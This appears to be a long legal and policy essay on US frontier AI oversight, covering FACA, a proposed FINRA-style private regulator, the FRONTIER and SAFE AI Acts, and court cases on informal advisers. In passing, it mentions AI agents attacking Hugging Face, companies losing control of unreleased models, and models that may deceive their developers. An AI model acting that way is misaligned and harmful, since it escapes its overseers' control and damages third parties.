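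When officials consult people without forming a committee, FOIA is often the only way left to get their advice disclosed. In September 2026 a watchdog group sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier AI models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Even if the group wins, it may not learn what the companies asked for until after the government has agreed to it.

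### Candour, the President's powers and delay

People may speak less frankly in front of reporters and competitors. Officials need to hear about unpatched weaknesses in AI models, but a company is unlikely to describe one in its own model at an open meeting. Closed sessions handle such cases fairly well. Members may also gather facts and prepare in private, as long as they deliberate in public. But embarrassment is not a ground for closing a meeting, so an adviser who thinks a policy is failing may have to say so in public or keep quiet.

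Publicity can also give criticism more force. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired a NASA astrophysics committee that the agency closed in 2025, told Bloomberg Law (*Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*) that the committee had the credibility to draw attention to serious problems inside the agency. Her experience is only one case, but it suggests that advisers can sometimes be candid in public.

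The constitutional objection is that the President holds the executive power, so Congress may not dictate whom he consults or in what setting. In a 1989 case about advice on choosing federal judges, three Supreme Court justices accepted a version of this argument. An appeals court had a similar worry about FOIA, which it thought could become a "congressional intrusion into the conduct of the President's daily operations" if it reached his closest staff.

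This objection is strong when the President calls a few people he trusts, weaker for a formal council that he creates, names and publicises, and weaker still for a panel that advises a department. Congress creates and funds departments, so it can normally set conditions on how they take advice. Presidents have also worked within the act for decades. Joe Biden's 2023 order extending PCAST and Trump's 2025 order extending other committees both cited the act.

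Delay may be the more serious problem for AI. If a new model alarmed officials on Monday, they normally could not have a chartered panel by Friday. A new agency committee needs a written justification, a public notice and then at least a week's wait, unless GSA grants an exception. Officials would probably call experts one by one instead. The more burdensome the act is, the more advice officials get out of public view. Money is a smaller concern. A fruit and vegetable committee that the Agriculture Department closed had spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on travel.

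### The cuts of 2025

On 19 February 2025 Trump ordered a reduction in federal bodies, including advisory committees. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the aims as more accountability, less waste and more innovation. The Open Government Federal Advisory Committee, which advised on transparency, closed within a week, according to Government Executive's *Advisory government transparency committee terminated* (2025).

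By late October 2025, the administration had closed about 160 committees, according to Bloomberg Law's analysis of GSA data. It had created six that year. In a typical year since 1997, the government closed 39 and created 47. Some of the closures may be of unneeded committees, which Congress asked in 1972 to have closed. But the administration closed almost a third of the 160 against the advice of the agencies that ran them, which is hard to reconcile with a review of whether each was still useful.

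GSA then rewrote its regulation on committees with effect from 16 December 2025, about a year after its first update since 2001. General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) presents the change as removing text that no statute requires and making committees more accountable. GSA's head ratified the new text in January 2026. The main duties remain because they are in the act, which GSA cannot amend. But the guidance on balanced membership looks thinner. In 2024 Stuessy and Marchsteiner described a "membership balance plan" that agencies had to submit, whereas the current text calls for criteria for selecting members.

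In 2011 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give the public more access to advisory committee records, but the bill had gone no further by June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2012).

The government still needs advice after it closes a committee. The National Institutes of Health closed more than two dozen boards whose work included reviewing grant applications, and moved much of that work to temporary panels that FACA does not cover, Bloomberg Law reported. Dismissed advisers can also return. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its main advisory council in January 2025, including Marc Andreessen, and later reappointed him. He has since also joined PCAST.

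## The case that private bodies may not hold regulatory power

Some lawyers think the Constitution keeps regulatory power inside the government. Morgan (2026) writes in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that "the presidency can't be privatized." These lawyers would object to a private AI regulator even if it held every meeting in public and gave half its seats to critics of the industry.

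Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a non-profit law firm that promotes free markets, opposes a "FINRA for frontier AI". He says the idea is winning support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Major developers would submit their models to an industry-funded body, which would examine each model before release and monitor it afterwards. The body's rules would have the force of law, though a federal agency could veto them. Morgan doubts that this is good policy, but he thinks the Constitution forbids it even if it would work.

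This objection combines two complaints, that companies should not make binding rules for their competitors and that people who exercise federal power, biased or not, should answer to the President. A body run by retired judges with no stake in AI would resolve the complaint about bias but not the one about accountability. Three Supreme Court justices have touched on both complaints without deciding either.

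### Rules that competitors make

In the 1930s the Supreme Court twice struck down laws that let industries help regulate themselves. One of them, the National Industrial Recovery Act, allowed the President to approve "codes of fair competition" that industry groups had written. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* explains that in *Schechter Poultry* (1935) the Court held that Congress had given the President almost no standard for accepting or rejecting a code. His approval therefore did not save the codes. An agency that adopts an industry's AI standard would also need a statute that says what the standard is for. But a fairly vague statute would probably be enough, because the Court has not struck down a delegation to an agency since 1935.

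*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) is closer to the worry about AI companies. The law in that case let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It reasoned that officials are "presumptively disinterested", while the large producers might have interests opposed to those of the companies they were regulating. It held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

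Suppose the three largest AI developers could require every company to spend six months testing a model before release. They might sincerely believe in the test, but it would also delay a start-up with only enough money for four months, and the start-up would have no official to complain to. Justia also raises the concern that private bodies, unlike agencies, typically don't have to build a public record that lets a court check their decisions.

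This is the best-established part of the objection, and even Volokh, who rejects a special doctrine for private bodies, accepts it. But it is fairly narrow. After the 1940 coal case, *Carter Coal* does not stop companies from drafting rules for officials to decide on, and it does not obviously apply to a private body whose directors have no interest in the industry.

### Regulators whom no official appointed

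The Appointments Clause covers people who exercise significant federal authority in a continuing position established by law. The President normally nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking "inferior officers". Morgan sees two safeguards in this system. The President can dismiss a disobedient official, and Congress has a say if the President wants to appoint a bad one.

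In June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the argument for presidential control by ruling six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress may not restrict the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated making rules for private parties, judging cases in-house and suing on the government's behalf as executive power. On the same day it let Federal Reserve governors keep their removal protections because of the central bank's distinct history.

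The foundation applied this reasoning to FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, a case in the federal appeals court in Washington. William Kielczewski asked the court to review a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order upholding FINRA's disciplinary decision against him. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting him and asked the court to void the order, arguing that FINRA had no properly appointed officers. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the foundation filed on 22 July 2026.

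The brief describes FINRA as effectively a government agency. FINRA applies federal securities law as well as its own rules, and it can expel a broker from the industry, though it cannot sue in federal court to collect a fine. Its hearing officers do much the same work as the SEC's administrative law judges, whom the Supreme Court held in 2018 to be officers of the United States. Frank-Holzner (2025) makes a similar case, noting that FINRA officials write rules, judge complaints, issue advisory opinions and decide who is eligible to take part.

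The foundation also fears that Congress will use private companies to get around *Slaughter*. It imagines a "Federal Trade Corporation" that licenses every business trading across state lines and cancels the licence of any that disobeys. Congress probably cannot create an AI commission whose members the President may not dismiss at will. But if the FINRA model is lawful, Congress could give the same powers to a non-profit company whose directors the President does not appoint. Some people who want AI safety decisions kept out of politics might see that as an advantage.

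PIABA (2023), an association of lawyers who represent investors, replied in an earlier case that FINRA's officials are not officers because they lack significant independent power to decide. According to the court in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), FINRA must notify the SEC of any final sanction, and the person sanctioned may appeal to the SEC. The SEC can then confirm, change or cancel the sanction, after which the person can appeal to a federal appeals court.

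This reply helps FINRA, but it may not be enough. An appeal does not automatically suspend the penalty, so a broker may be out of work while the SEC considers the case. The SEC could also review the decisions of its own administrative law judges, and the Supreme Court still held in 2018 that they were officers. But those judges worked for a government agency, and the Court did not decide whether the clause applies to someone who works for a private company.

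### What the three dissenting justices said

Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in the 2025 telephone fund case, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, did not decide whether the FCC had given the private Administrator too much power. They thought Congress had unlawfully let the FCC set a tax without a rate or a cap, which was enough for them to reject the scheme.

Gorsuch described the Administrator as "dominated" by "industry insiders". Under FCC rules, most of its directors represent telephone carriers or groups that benefit from the fund, such as schools and libraries. The charge on carriers rose from less than 4 percent of their relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025. Gorsuch acknowledged that this was partly because revenue from services such as long-distance calls shrank, but the fund's spending also nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation.

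Gorsuch's partial explanation for why insiders tolerated a growing charge on their own industry is that carriers may pass the cost on to customers through their phone bills. Customers would then bear the cost, whereas in *Carter Coal* smaller competitors stood to lose. The directors of an AI regulator might similarly approve an expensive test because all their companies could raise prices to pay for it. The test might still be worth the money, but the companies' agreement would be poor evidence of that.

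In a footnote, Gorsuch listed questions that the parties had not properly raised, including whether Congress had authorised the FCC to pass work to a private company, whether the directors' financial stake violated due process, and whether the company's leaders were officers who needed proper appointment. Opponents of a private AI regulator therefore cannot count on these three justices' votes, though they can reasonably hope that the justices would consider their arguments.

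By contrast, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule, and cited Volokh's article. Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* reads the majority opinion as leaving that question open.

### When a private company counts as government

Congress cannot settle the matter by calling a company private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995) the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government when it came to free speech. The Court relied on three facts:

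- Congress had created the company by statute.
- The company existed to pursue governmental objectives.
- The government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

In 2015, in the dispute over Amtrak's regulatory power, the Court again treated Amtrak as governmental. It considered more of Amtrak's relationship with the government, including who defined its mission, specified many of its daily operations and supervised its budget. Since then, some courts have looked beyond the three *Lebron* facts, according to the Congressional Research Service.

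FINRA does not fit the *Lebron* test well, mainly because the government does not appoint its board. In one challenge to FINRA, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt a proceeding partly because the plaintiff had conceded that the government did not control FINRA. The foundation quotes *Lebron*'s warning that Congress may not escape the Constitution "by simply resorting to the corporate form". But the *Lebron* test depends on who controls the company, so the foundation needs courts to consider what the company does instead.

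Critics argue that FINRA has a legal problem whether it is governmental or private, according to an account of Alpine Securities' challenge on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. If FINRA is governmental, its officials need proper appointments, and the people it accuses have constitutional rights against it. If it is private, it may not wield regulatory power without enough government supervision.

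Critics also say that FINRA enjoys the advantages of both private and governmental status. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a disciplinary ruling, the hearing officer rejected due process claims because the Constitution restrains only the government and those closely tied to it. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a law firm that opposes much of the administrative state, argued in support of Alpine that FINRA "cannot have it both ways" (NCLA).

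But a body may be both private and lawfully subordinate if the industry picks its board and a federal agency reviews its decisions. The *Lebron* test depends mainly on who chooses the directors, while the subordination test depends on who supervises the work. The brief in *Kielczewski* cites the SEC's power to change or veto every FINRA rule as evidence that FINRA is really an agency. A judge could use the same power to show that FINRA is a properly supervised private body, which is roughly how Judge Beryl Howell ruled against Alpine in April 2026, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports.

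A developer whose model failed a private regulator's test could still lose its business through a process with fewer constitutional protections than an agency would have to provide. The developer could later appeal to an agency and then a court, but this would help only if it survived until the appeals ended.

### How much FINRA's survival proves

Anyone who argues that there cannot be a FINRA for AI has to explain why FINRA still exists. Twenty-four brokers in New York agreed on rules for their own trading in 1792, long before any federal securities regulator existed. Congress required virtually all securities traders to join a self-regulatory organization in 1983, and FINRA took its present form through a merger in 2007. The foundation replies that only the recent history counts, because the early brokers regulated themselves without federal power.

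In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's challenge. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that this left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges. The case had reached the Court at a preliminary stage. The Justice Department opposed review, calling the case an "especially poor vehicle", but did not defend FINRA's structure, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. The firm suspects that the administration was waiting for a better case. *Slaughter* came a year later, so the refusal is little evidence of how the Court would rule now.

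Other challenges have ended before judges reached the constitutional question. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reported that a federal judge in North Carolina held in March 2026 that he had no jurisdiction over a broker's suit. In June a federal appeals court ruled in the case of Eric Smith, who controlled a FINRA member firm but had never registered with FINRA himself. FINRA found that Smith had misled investors, barred him from working with its members and ordered him to repay $130,000. He argued that a private body could not punish someone who had never joined.

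The court disagreed, because the statute also covers people associated with a member firm, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Smith also claimed a right to a jury trial but had not first raised it with the SEC. The majority still said he "may well have been entitled" to one, and another judge questioned whether Congress can make brokers give up that right to do business.

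FINRA's long record is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, since a practice can last for decades without a definitive ruling. It is still evidence, because judges who have reached the broader arguments have mostly sided with FINRA, except in a 2024 appeals ruling on immediate expulsions. Courts may also hesitate to upset a system that polices a whole industry. PIABA warned that if the Appointments Clause applied to FINRA's officials, FINRA could not enforce its rules until Congress amended the law.

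### Designing a body that escapes the objection

Congress could avoid that problem with a new AI regulator by writing the appointments into the original statute. An agency head could appoint the hearing officers and anyone else with real power over developers. This would answer much of Morgan's argument, although a strict version of it might also cover the examiners who test models. Examiners who only report their findings to an agency seem less likely to count as officers than people who decide whether a model may be released.

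But after *Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss the agency head at will, so the regulator would lose much of its independence from the White House. A developer that had angered the President might then prefer a board chosen by its competitors, despite the Court's warning in *Carter Coal* about giving businesses regulatory power over their competitors.

Congress could deal with bias separately, by requiring that a majority of the board have no ties to AI companies and leaving the final decision on rules to an agency. Stronger review would also help. The law review article *Between Contract and Command* proposes that the SEC or a federal court decide a case afresh when FINRA punishes non-members under federal law or expels someone from the industry. For AI, the reviewing agency or court would decide for itself whether a model was dangerous, rather than asking only whether the private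 regulator had been reasonable. This review would not satisfy the foundation if an official the government had not appointed still made the first decision.

A voluntary body would largely avoid the constitutional objection. The 1792 brokers didn't need presidential appointments because they regulated one another by agreement. AI companies could do the same by contract, hiring private examiners and expelling members who broke the rules, within the limits of antitrust law. But a developer with a dangerous model could refuse to join, so supporters of a FINRA for AI want compulsory membership.

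## The case that government should write AI safety standards itself

A private AI regulator can be constitutional and still be a bad idea. On 16 September 2026, twenty advocacy groups and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that any AI law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, signed and published the letter (ARI 2026). The other signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen, which is one of the groups suing over Project Meridian.

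Their argument was about trust rather than the Constitution. They said AI companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also pointed to that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents. The best known was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also prompted ten members of the House to call for urgent legislation on the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

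The groups made three demands, which they called a minimum:

- The government sets safety standards that are mandatory and enforceable.
- Independent auditors examine advanced models, whether or not the companies agree. The groups want more checks before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one.
- Federal law sets a floor, and states remain free to go further.

The first demand is vague because, by the logic of the 1940 coal case, an agency that adopted an industry draft unchanged would still have set the standard. The groups presumably want more than that, since they say companies cannot be trusted to make the rules. To meet that demand, Congress would have to give the agency enough staff to write its own drafts, as well as the power to reject drafts from others.

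The usual warning about letting an industry pay for its own oversight comes from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, so a strict agency risked losing customers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy fits competing auditors better than it fits a single compulsory regulator. Brokers cannot leave FINRA for a more lenient rival, although they may still influence it through its board.

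ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking itself at first, because an independent market of private auditors does not exist yet. The government could gradually hand the work to private auditors it had approved, but it would always keep the authority to act if they failed.

### Who does what under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House sent it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it has not come to a vote. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, and the full text will follow. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

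The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
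| Large frontier | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a verifier that the government has licensed |

Three parties would each write part of the standard. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. Each large developer would then write its own framework, including the risk thresholds it uses to judge its models. Private verifiers would propose the benchmarks and methods for assessing whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, and the Under Secretary could license a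 verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate.

Congress would set the overall test. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. This test leaves a great deal to the verifier's judgment. Two competent verifiers who agree on how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack could still disagree about how much its contribution to medicine is worth.

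The developer chooses and pays both the annual auditor and the verifier, though the bill limits the obvious abuses. The annual auditor and the developer may not hold financial interests in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a finished report before the government sees it. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings.

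Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers. The credit-rating example suggests that competition could reward leniency if developers choose whom to hire. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The main deterrent against lax verification is therefore the threat of losing a licence, and an Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three verifiers existed.

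Public officials would enforce the bill. The US Attorney General, and any state attorney general who opts in, could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. This would probably help the bill in court, because private bodies would report to officials, who would make the decisions.

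The bill penalises a very large developer for failing to retain a verifier, withholding records or not responding to a report. It does not list a poor assessment as a violation, so a bad result would not automatically stop a developer from proceeding, although the Under Secretary's regulations could say when a developer must fix a problem. A developer must also comply with its own framework, but one that promised little would have less to violate unless the government's minimum requirements prevented this.

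### State law and the SAFE AI Act

The FRONTIER Act does not meet the groups' third demand. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. The summary names California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI.

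Supporters of a national AI bill want to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer that sells one model across the country might otherwise have to build it for the strictest state. But state laws also protect the public if the federal regulator is weak, which matters more to people who already expect industry to influence that regulator.

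Safety advocates objected more to an earlier draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping limits on state law. The July bill narrowed those limits. In comments carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI praised the change and called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI's own plan accepts a narrow, conditional limit on state laws, so some signatories of the September letter may be willing to bargain on this point.

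The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would let states go further. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, but did not say who would hire the outsiders. A discussion draft followed on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported, so the House has yet to consider a formal bill.

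Jacobs presented the proposal with the line "No industry gets to police itself", but the provisions she announced are more modest. Companies might still write their own safety frameworks, in which case the government's influence would depend on how detailed its requirements were and whether anyone competent checked the frameworks.

### Staff, speed and political control

The most practical objection is that the government lacks the staff to write the standards. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. This official would have to write rules for frameworks, license verifiers, set conflict-of-interest requirements and decide which changes to a model are substantial. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover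 the cost of registering them.

Supporters of a self-regulator say industry money would let it pay market wages, free of government salary limits. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* makes this argument, and also argues that industry capture is a danger under any scheme and that a formal, public process would be better than today's opaque lobbying.

Both points are fair, but neither requires a private regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Congress could fund an AI agency the same way and exempt it from normal pay scales. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is already a formal, public process. However, Congress would have to agree to these changes, and a new agency would need time to recruit, while an industry body could borrow engineers from its members at once. Borrowing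 them would bring back the conflict of interest criticized in the September letter.

A related worry is that federal rulemaking is too slow for AI. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, argues that frontier AI moves on "a different clock" from federal rulemaking. The *Examiner* had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers rather than fixing technical standards in law. Verifiers could update their tests as models change, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete.

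Verification would still start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the day the rules came out, a developer could wait about eighteen months after the law passed before hiring a verifier. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

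Supporters of government standards should worry most about the objection that such standards allow political control. According to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. ARI itself complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". An official can use that power to favour friendly companies as easily as to stop dangerous models. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private body under federal supervision, which might reduce the White House's influence over each release. Gavoor adds that executive policy on AI varies from one administration to the next.

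The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these concerns by limiting the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model. The Secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

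These limits would give the companies real protection that they lack now. But the Secretary only has to consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, and may reject the advice. The President can dismiss the Secretary. An administration might also restrict a model on some other ground, such as foreign policy, and argue that the bill's limits do not apply.

### Keeping the money apart

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a middle course. They think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable if its designers split the work into three separately funded parts. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

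The first part is the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral, non-industry sources would fund these. The second part is shared testing infrastructure, which would let different evaluators get comparable results. AI companies would fund it through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would do the third part, the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an institution like RAND, which can handle classified research, with a civil liberties group like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

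They would also tie each company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that a company unhappy with its results could not quietly withdraw either. Today, each company decides release by release whether to grant access. Because the science of frontier testing is not settled, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a particular day.

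This design differs from the September letter in that the government would not write the tests, though a small group in the intelligence community would share information about threats to improve them. Nguyen and colleagues want to keep both the companies and the security agencies from controlling the specifications. They fear that an evaluator that grew too close to the agencies would become an intelligence body without the usual protections, and that allies would not trust its judgements.

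Neutral funding may be hard to find. Congress could cut any money it provides, and a foundation whose wealth comes from technology shares may not count as neutral. Companies could also still influence the specifications despite the split between parts, because they would own much of the knowledge behind the shared tools, and the tools limit what a specification can usefully require. For example, if the companies' software could measure whether a model writes malware but not whether it deceives its developers, the specification writers would have to leave deception out or find someone else to pay for the missing test.

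## Which advisers the committee law reaches, and what courts do about breaches

A group has to open its meetings and balance its membership only if the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers it. Officials who have taken advice in private usually argue that the act doesn't apply, and courts have ruled on these disputes since the 1970s. Coverage depends on who set the group up, who runs it, whether its members advise as a group, and whether any of them come from outside the government. Only one of the leading cases concerns an AI body.

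### Advice from a private organisation

For decades the Justice Department asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, to rate potential federal judges. The Washington Legal Foundation, which now opposes a FINRA for AI, asked that committee for the candidates' names and for its reports and minutes. When the committee refused, the foundation sued the department, and Public Citizen joined the case. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) the Supreme Court held that FACA did not apply to the committee.

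The department plainly "utilized" the committee in the ordinary sense of the word. Justice William Brennan thought Congress could not have meant the word that broadly, because a President who asked the leaders of a veterans' post for their views on military policy would then need a charter. He relied instead on the fact that the bar association had formed the committee privately, without prompting or money from the government, and that officials did not manage it. The three justices who rested their votes on the President's constitutional powers thought, with some reason, that this reading strained the text.

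The same reasoning protects the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It is less certain to protect a body that companies create at officials' request, because Brennan relied partly on the bar committee's private origin. That uncertainty might extend to an industry self-regulator that the White House had called for and then consulted about federal policy.

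### Outsiders at an official meeting

In January 1993 President Bill Clinton set up a task force on health care reform. Its members were cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, except for its chair, his wife Hillary Clinton, who held no government job. If she counted as an outsider, the task force had to meet in public. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the First Lady was in effect a government official for this purpose, so the task force was exempt.

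The judges were more suspicious of the large working group that served it, which included 40 special government employees. They warned that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could hire ten private citizens for two days and call them a committee of government staff. They sent the question back to the trial court for more facts, and said that a consultant who regularly took part like a member might count as one. They also said that a committee normally has an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, a test that courts still use.

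In *In re Cheney* (2005), the full D.C. Circuit dropped the idea that a regular guest might count as a member. President George W. Bush had asked Vice President Dick Cheney and a group of officials in 2001 to develop an energy policy. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. The court ruled against them, holding that an outsider is a member only if he has a vote on the committee's decisions or, where it works by consensus, a veto. Otherwise he is like an aide who accompanies a cabinet secretary, however much influence he has.

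The members of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, are all officials, so under *Cheney* it could invite the heads of the six companies that signed the September accord to every meeting and adopt their drafts line by line, as long as none of them had a vote or a veto. A vote seems a poor measure of influence when the officials depend on the company heads to explain the technology. The test may be stricter for a panel inside a department, because the judges in *Cheney* were trying to avoid a clash with the President's constitutional right to seek advice.

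*VoteVets Action Fund v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021) is the best precedent for people who want to challenge informal advisers. Three members of Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, including Marvel's chairman Ike Perlmutter, allegedly advised the department on policy and personnel during Trump's first term. None held a government post, and nobody had filed a charter for the group. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the D.C. Circuit revived it, holding that the plaintiffs had described a group that could be an advisory committee. The court wrote that Congress wanted to stop informal committees "from exerting improper or one-sided influence", a passage that CREW, Public Citizen and POGO quote in their Project Meridian complaint.

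The court decided only whether the case could continue, so it did not find that the three men were a committee. Still, officials cannot count on avoiding FACA just by skipping the paperwork. A few AI investors who held regular calls with a department and, at its request, gave it recommendations they had agreed on would be in a similar position to the three men.

### The national AI commission

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the President and Congress on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included Safra Catz of Oracle, who is now on PCAST. The Commission received more than 100 briefings, but it met in private and published no notices, agendas or minutes.

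The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked in September 2019 to attend the Commission's meetings and see its papers, and sued two weeks later. Judge Trevor McFadden refused an emergency order, but in December he ruled that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covered the Commission, which then began to release records. The government used this ruling to argue that the Commission was exempt from FACA, because FOIA applies to agencies and an agency cannot also be an advisory committee.

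McFadden rejected the argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Congress had set up the commission and told it to make recommendations to the President, which closely matched FACA's definition of an advisory committee. The same law exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FACA but not the AI commission, and Congress did not add an exemption when it had another chance a year later.

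The government also claimed that the commissioners were "permanent part-time" federal employees, which would have made the Commission an internal government committee. McFadden thought they were not permanent, because Congress had appointed them only for the life of a temporary body. He called their work intermittent rather than part-time, because they all had day jobs and the full Commission met every other month.

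The judge ordered the Commission to announce its meetings, let the public in and make its records available. By then it had existed for almost two years, and its final report was due in nine months. The order gave EPIC all the access it needed for the Commission's remaining time, but EPIC had already missed the meetings at which the commissioners formed their first views.

McFadden's ruling does not bind other judges, but his reasoning would make it difficult for a President to exempt a panel of AI executives by giving each of them a temporary federal job. Congress could exempt the next AI commission with one sentence of legislation.

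### Who can sue, and how

FACA does not expressly give private people a right to sue over a breach, and courts have become unwilling to infer one. EPIC did not claim to have such a right. Plaintiffs rely on other laws instead.

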